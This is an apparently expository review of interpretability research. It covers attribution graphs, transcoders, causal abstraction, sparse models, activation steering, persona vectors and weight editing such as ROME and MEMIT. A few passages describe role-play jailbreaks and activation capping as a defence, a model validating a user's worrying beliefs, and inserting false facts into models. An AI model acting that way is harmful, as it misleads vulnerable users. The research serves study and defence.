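A graph records one run and doesn't give a general method. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9 and others that estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. But in a joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs instead contain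 separate look-up features for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders "shatter" shapes like the helix because training rewards them for preserving information, not geometry.

According to the review, other groups' versions of the method reproduce many of the original findings, though mostly on small models with less interesting behaviour.

### What fixed attention hides

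Fixing the attention shares makes the calculation possible, but it means the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

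Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The missing step can also be broken down into features. An attention score compares a query from the current token with a key from an earlier one, and both come from streams that are sums of features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs, apart from error terms:

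score = sum over all pairs of aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the current token, aⱼ that of a feature at the earlier one, and wᵢⱼ a weight fixed by the head's matrices. If "this word is Aunt" has an activation of 2, "the previous word was Aunt" has an activation of 3 at "Sally", and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this kind of explanation to attribution graphs. The drawback is the number of pairs, since 200 active features at each token make 40,000 pairs for one head. Several heads may also share a single job, in which case explaining one of them isn't enough.

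The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University also replaces the attention heads. Its low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, uses thousands of small heads to imitate an attention layer, with only a few active at a time. The team calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports an early test on a two-layer transformer. The test produced a clear graph for the "Aunt Sally" kind of repetition, but the transformer was too weak to do anything more interesting.

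*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia now draws these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles stand for Lorsa heads and circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows which features, individually and in pairs, contributed most to that head attending from one token to another. The Dallas graph is also available in this form. This fills the gap in principle, but only for a small model so far, and the attention layers now have their own approximation errors.

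Another approach is to retrain the model so that it attends to fewer places. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. But the graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

### Does the replacement compute the answer in the same way?

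A transcoder is trained to match an MLP's outputs, but it can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, and that the difference would appear only on unusual inputs. In the Copenhagen example, the graph built with per-layer transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the simpler cross-layer graph does not. If the original model does reinforce them this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

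They respond that they train the transcoders on varied text, make them match every layer and not just the final answer, and test the results by intervention. Over 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features, which had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

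Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise a more serious doubt. They examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies account for over half of all feature activations. The remaining features seem to have much less to do with how the MLP works:

- **Retraining.** The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In most set-ups, the majority of features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred, close to the 20,480 neurons in the layer when positive and negative activations count separately.
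- **Response to small changes.** They compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates. The similarity was only about 0.3 out of 1. The neuron copies alone achieved the same score, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

Graphs can also be drawn with neurons instead of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but then they kept only the strongest neurons and corrected the layer's output with one learned matrix. With these changes, the model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than with transcoders. The neurons still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately, which suggests that part of what transcoders reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour.

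Transcoders have some advantages over neurons. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Gemma Scope's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons at the usual graph sizes. Some of the other features may be real, since the Jacobian comparison covers only small changes and the study concentrated on per-layer transcoders in models of up to 27 billion weights. The evidence on cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for Haiku, is preliminary. In two small models, the features that relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons the least.

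The Texas swap result still holds despite this criticism, because the swap changed the original model's answer. The edges are less certain, especially those between features that might disappear if someone retrained the transcoder. Most of the largest open models have many experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models in practice, because a transcoder should have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, and these layers already have so many neurons.

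## Can an explanation be stated exactly enough to be tested?

An attribution graph contains exact numbers, but the explanation a researcher draws from it ("the model works out the state, then names its capital") is in ordinary English, so people can disagree about what would count against it. To formalise an explanation, researchers write it as a program or a causal diagram, specify which part of the network carries out each step, and decide beforehand which results would prove it false.

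### Copying a step from one run into another

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The explanation holds if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. A researcher claims that it first computes x + y, then adds z, and that an activation A holds x + y. An interchange intervention tests this:

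1. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and it answers 6.
2. The researcher runs it on a source input, (4, 7, 5), and saves A. If the claim is right, A now holds 11.
3. The researcher runs the base input again and overwrites A with the saved value.
4. The diagram predicts 11 + 3 = 14. Any other answer counts against the claim.

| Answer after the swap | What A seems to hold |
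|---|---|
| 14 | x + y, as claimed |
| 9 | Only x, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| 11 | Only y, since 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| 16 | The whole sum |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |

A probe could miss the problem in the last row, because it only reads A.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network and the diagram give the same answer. Researchers choose how high the accuracy must be before they accept the diagram as an approximation.

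In trained networks, a step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find the two intermediate results in any group of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of activations so that each result could correspond to a direction. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation that makes the network's output match the algorithm's as often as possible when these results are swapped between inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. The task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers.

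### Can the mapping do the work itself?

If researchers adjust the mapping until the swaps succeed, they may be measuring the mapping more than the network. This can happen even in the addition example. Suppose the network stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them in one final step, without ever computing x + y. A rotation can still pick out the direction along which the first two neurons rise together. Swapping in the source's value along that direction changes those neurons from 1 and 2 to 5 and 6, and the network outputs 14, as the diagram predicts. A diagram that adds y and z first would pass the test just as easily.

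Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove much more generally that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the activations at each layer still distinguish all inputs, that some activation can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the mapping can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and write back an activation that produces the required answer.

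They also tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". With a small neural network as the mapping, the diagram reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a linear mapping, the diagram's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task.

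One reply is to allow only linear mappings, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this restriction formally, and other research suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the mapping's training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping exists, because the mapping lets someone control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model could handle variations of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

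This seems a sensible standard, and a comparison with an untrained network should probably go with it. But it doesn't settle every case. In the addition example, both wrong diagrams would pass for any three numbers. Inspecting the weights would rule out both diagrams, because the weights show a single step that adds all three numbers.

### Proving something from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much they can prove about a model's accuracy with its help. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights.

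The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, and the explanation helps it do so. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copies whatever it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They show that if the model is right on every such sequence that can be made from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by replacing the attention scores with a simple approximation. The proofs assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

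| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the worst cases for different parts of the model can't always occur together. One part might do worst when the final number is 5 and another when it is 60. A proof that adds both worst cases allows for an input that can't exist. The better proof first separates out how each part behaves on average, which doubles the guarantee at about the same proof length.

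Each proof method gives a valid lower bound for any model with this design, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Among proofs of similar length that used the simplified attention rule, the guarantees tended to be stronger for models that followed the rule more closely. A proof's length and the strength of its guarantee therefore give a rough measure of how simple and accurate the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs in this way for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, and cites further work on the method from 2024 and 2025.

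The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues ran into this even in a single-layer model. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work might estimate typical behaviour instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

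### Transformers as programs

An explanation in the form of a program needs a language that matches what transformers can do. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one called RASP. Its "select" operation chooses which positions to attend to, "aggregate" averages a value over them, and other operations work on each position separately, like an MLP. A program to track how deeply a list is nested might be:

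opens = 1 where the token is "[", and 0 elsewhere

share = aggregate(select(all tokens so far), opens)

After "[1, 2" the share is 1 in 4, or 0.25, and after "[[1, 2" it is 2 in 5, or 0.4. A cut-off between these values would distinguish the flat list from the nested one.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know the resulting model's algorithm in advance, so they can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the weights are readable because of the compiler, and training may not produce weights that are as easy to read.

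Recovering a program from a trained network is harder. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers to learn circuits that resemble RASP programs. Michaud and colleagues (2024) automatically extracted programs from recurrent networks, an older design that reads input one item at a time. However, the state of each of these networks was only two numbers.

### Training a model with few connections

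OpenAI has tried to make ordinary training produce simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they zeroed all but the largest entries in each matrix. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in a thousand.

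They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To remove a neuron or another small part, they fixed its activation at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

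Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text and another applies a cut-off, much as in the RASP program above. This explanation makes two predictions that could fail. A long list should dilute the average, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Both mistakes occurred in the full model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for this kind of prediction, and I would give it more weight than the circuit's small size.

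Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a possible way around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

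### Small circuits can be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on models trained on simple English stories, but found that the search for small circuits can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to output "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No sensible model would do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

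Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been doing something else.

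Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits. One reply to the post explains that a search can remove important parts whose effects cancel out, and proposes removing random or deliberately awkward combinations instead.

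### When does a single weight matter?

Weightpedia, a website by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, examines individual weights without choosing a task. It takes one non-zero weight at a time from the MLP layers and tests whether a short Python function can predict where in a text that weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

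To find such a function, the researchers set the weight to zero and record which predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 functions. The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except where a function returns "true", and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

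Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" lowers the loss to 2.341, it recovers 90% of the damage. Restoring it only where the function returns "false" should recover almost none. A function passes if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the damage, the second recovers at most 25%, and the function returns "true" for no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten new samples of text.

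| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. The pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights easier to explain, but most non-zero weights still fail the test.

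Some of those failures may come from the functions, which mostly check one token or its immediate neighbours and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string" or "this phrase refers to a person". Even a function that passes predicts only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation.

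## How do tools change behaviour while the model runs?

Most of the interventions so far were tests, in which a researcher changed an activation to find out what it did. The same kind of change can also control how a model behaves, which researchers call steering. In the simplest version, the software adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token:

h_new = h + a v

Here v is the direction of a concept or trait, and a is the strength. Negative values of a push the model away from the concept or trait. Swapping Jacobian-lens coordinates and editing an NLA explanation are more specialised ways of choosing what to add.

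### Finding a direction

The most common way to find v is to take a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that don't, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

What the two sets of examples share mostly cancels out, but any consistent difference between them remains in the vector, whether intended or not. If the cheerful examples are also longer, the "cheerful" vector will partly represent length.

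A researcher with an SAE can instead use the decoder direction of a feature whose label fits the concept. Researchers can also train a probe on the two sets of texts and use its weights as v.

### Clamping a feature

Clamping holds an SAE feature at a chosen value c, however active it would otherwise be. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure, which they take from a 2024 Anthropic paper by Templeton and colleagues. The software sets feature i to c, runs the decoder, and adds back the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All of this reduces to

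h_new = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's original strength and dᵢ its direction. With c = 10, an inactive feature gets a push of 10, and one already at 4 gets a push of 6.

Anthropic's best-known demonstration used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers clamped the feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024 the company briefly let the public chat with a version that mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

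### Choosing the strength

Suppose the final stream of a toy model has only two numbers, the score for "hair" and the score for the best other word, and that v = (1, 0). After "She brushed her", h is (2, 3), so the model slightly prefers "teeth". After "She brushed her hair", h is (0, 5), because "and" is a much better continuation than a second "hair". Softmax gives these probabilities:

| Strength a | "hair" after "She brushed her" | "hair" after "She brushed her hair" |
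|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 95% |

At a strength of 2, the model usually writes "hair" once and then continues. At 8, the push outweighs everything else the model has computed, and it writes "hair" again and again.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 with a hair feature at different strengths while it continued the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it did without steering. At the best strength, it wrote of "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and at high strength it wrote only "hair hair hair".

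Anyone can repeat this kind of experiment with the steering tool on Neuronpedia. The user picks a feature or supplies a custom vector, chooses a chat or reasoning model, and sets the steering strength, temperature (how randomly the program picks tokens) and random seed. Keeping the seed fixed makes it easier to see what a change in strength does. Programs can use the same functions through an API.

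### AxBench: steering against prompting

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering a model with prompting it and with fine-tuning it. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that included it and 72 that didn't, which the methods could train on. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

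A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, the score is zero, so a method gains nothing from writing "hair hair hair". The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. These are the scores for layer 20:

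| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through a small set of extra weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained specifically for the task | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Probe | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Probes did badly here even though they detected concepts as well as difference in means did. Both scored 0.94 at detection, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe only has to separate two sets of texts, and the direction that does this best may have little to do with how the model produces the concept.

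SAE features have a similar problem. Arad and colleagues found that few features both respond to a concept in the input and make the model write about it. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. They therefore kept only the features that made the expected words more likely, which raised the score on the 9B model to 0.546. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to Wu and colleagues' figures, and unfiltered features already scored 0.293 in Arad and colleagues' own set-up. Filtering also removes the concepts that have no good feature, which makes the task easier.

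Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the best-matched features worked nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

### What later methods changed

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompting works better. They ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic", and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation:

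strength = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets w, b and the direction v to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes. A-PSR, the version that does this at every layer, scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model. It did better than prompting on both, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. *Control Reinforcement Learning* also varies the intervention by token. It trains a policy to pick which SAE feature to turn up at each token and logs the choices.

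*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single push with three smaller ones. A small network called FLAS computes a push from a written description of the concept and the current activation, then recomputes it from the new activation after each push. After training on 16,000 concepts, FLAS can steer towards concepts that were not in its training data. For these concepts, it scored 1.015 on the 2B model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model it beat prompting by only 0.022.

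Some steering methods can therefore beat prompting on AxBench, but they use trained networks or intervene at many layers. Simply adding a vector (h + a v), with the direction taken from averages or an SAE, remains far behind.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to produce one automatically from a description of the trait. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the pipeline generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. The model answers each question ten times under each instruction. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or in which the instruction didn't work. The vector is the difference in means of the remaining answers.

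The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main uses for persona vectors. Applying a vector with negative strength suppresses a trait, such as one that fine-tuning introduced by accident, and measuring activations along the vector shows whether the trait is appearing. The vectors are less effective at producing a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits on Llama 3.2 3B, setting each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. Ordinary persona vectors scored 28.9 for how strongly the traits appeared, compared with 91.5 for prompting and 92.5 for A-PSR.

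### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots are trained to play one character, a helpful assistant, but they can slip into others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far it has moved away from the assistant character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The result, the Assistant Axis, closely matches the direction along which the roles vary most.

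Pushing Qwen away from the assistant end made it adopt human identities. When it was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. Extreme pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Ordinary conversations can have a milder effect. The models stayed close to the assistant end in simulated chats about coding and writing, but drifted away in chats that resembled therapy or turned to the AI's own nature.

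To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ along the axis:

h_new = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5 and a v of length 1, an activation at 3 along v moves to 5, while one at 7 stays at 7. The intervention therefore leaves most normal behaviour unchanged, unlike adding a constant amount to every activation. It worked best when applied to several neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

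Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that ask the model to act as a character who would comply) by nearly 60% in these two models. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose beliefs worried their family, "You're not losing touch with reality". With capping, it stopped encouraging those beliefs.

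These are good results for such a simple intervention, but many jailbreaks still succeeded. Without capping, jailbreaks worked 65–88% of the time across the three models. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests, so the results may slightly overstate the method's effect. They haven't tried the method on frontier models, reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models.

### Side effects

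AxBench measures only three things, and steering can change many others. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects overall. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and prompting raised it by 0.96, but A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.48 points and prompting by only 0.11. The overall figure counts eleven side effects equally, so someone who cares about only one of them might rank the methods differently.

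Some methods also worked less well when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined AxBench-style score, and A-PSR kept 92%. FLAS kept 43%, despite its strong results on AxBench.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time. A judge scored the outputs on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects don't come simply from disturbing the model.

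About 64% of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. This suggests that many steering vectors share a component mostly unrelated to their labels. Directions also overlap when a model packs many concepts into one space, and later layers may use the same direction for several purposes.

Ong and colleagues found that the angle between two steering vectors doesn't show whether they will have similar effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't predict opposite results. Researchers therefore can't tell how a new vector will affect refusals of harmful requests by measuring its angle to the refusal vector.

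Their own forecast allows for what happens between the steered layer and a later one:

effect of A on B ≈ p_B · (M v_A)

Here v_A is the steering vector for behaviour A, M is a map that approximates the layers in between, and p_B is a probe for behaviour B. Swapping A and B gives a different calculation, whose result can have the opposite sign. In 68–78% of cases, this method correctly predicted, without steering the model, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test, but not to replace the tests.

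### When is steering better than a prompt?

For most everyday purposes, it makes sense to try a better prompt first. Prompting works on closed models, needs no training data and usually does less damage. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

Steering has an advantage over prompting when someone needs to adjust the strength of an effect continuously, since a prompt has no numerical setting for strength. It also makes sense when users might argue with an instruction or override it with a jailbreak, because they can't switch off activation capping by writing a message. The evidence for capping is still limited to a few open models, though, and a determined attacker might find prompts that work despite it.

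Prompting and steering can also be combined. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions on Gemma 2 9B, which followed 85.7% of them with a prompt alone and 93.1% with single-layer steering added, with almost no loss of coherence. On a 7B Mistral model, the same combination raised the rate from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

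## How do tools edit a model's weights, and do the edits hold?

Unlike steering, a weight edit stays in the model until someone reverses it. Most research on weight edits is about knowledge editing, which means changing single facts without retraining the model. The best-known methods, called "locate-then-edit" methods, search for the layers that supply a fact, then calculate a small change to the matrices in those layers.

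### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method of this kind called ROME. To find where a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
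3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. They then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

They repeated the third run for each token and layer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

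### Changing what a layer returns

We can think of each neuron as a separate memory entry, with a pattern as its key and an output vector as its content. ROME instead treats the activations of all the neurons in a layer as a single key k. The layer's second matrix W turns this key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To change a fact, ROME changes the value that W returns for one key:

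- **The key** is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different openings.
- **The value** v comes from a search. The researchers look for a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer returned it, while leaving the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" roughly unchanged.
- **The new matrix** returns v for k and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

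W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and captures the directions most common among the other keys. The formula comes from earlier work on rewriting image generators. The change is called a rank-one update because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

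Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead. The difference v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited one, now returns (0, 1.4) instead of itself. If that key belongs to another landmark, the edit has also changed the information the model retrieves about that landmark.

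Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements for editing methods to insert into a model. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did as well on the edited prompts, but its score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

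### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. It balances the new facts against the old ones and chooses the change with the smallest total squared error:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the differences between the desired and current values, and C₀ summarises the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J got 96.7% of the edited facts right and 89.7% of their paraphrases. After 10,000 ROME edits, made one after another, it got only 21.0% of the edited facts right and lost almost all of its other knowledge.

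MEMIT can still damage old facts to fit the new ones better. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by completely protecting a set of old keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P restricts the edit Δ to those directions, so that ΔP multiplied by a protected key is zero. In sequential editing, another term in the objective penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits.

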